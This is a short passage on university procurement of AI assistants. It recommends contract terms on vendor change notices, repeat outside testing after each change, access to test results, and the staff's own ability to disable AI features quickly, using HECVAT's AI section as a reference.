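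The buyer can write the remaining points into the contract: notice before the vendor changes the model or adds a tool, a repeat of the outside test after each change, and access to the results. HECVAT's AI section also covers whether the vendor can disable AI features quickly. The university should find out before it signs whether its own staff can do this, because an attack on the assistant may begin at a weekend, when the vendor's support desk is closed.
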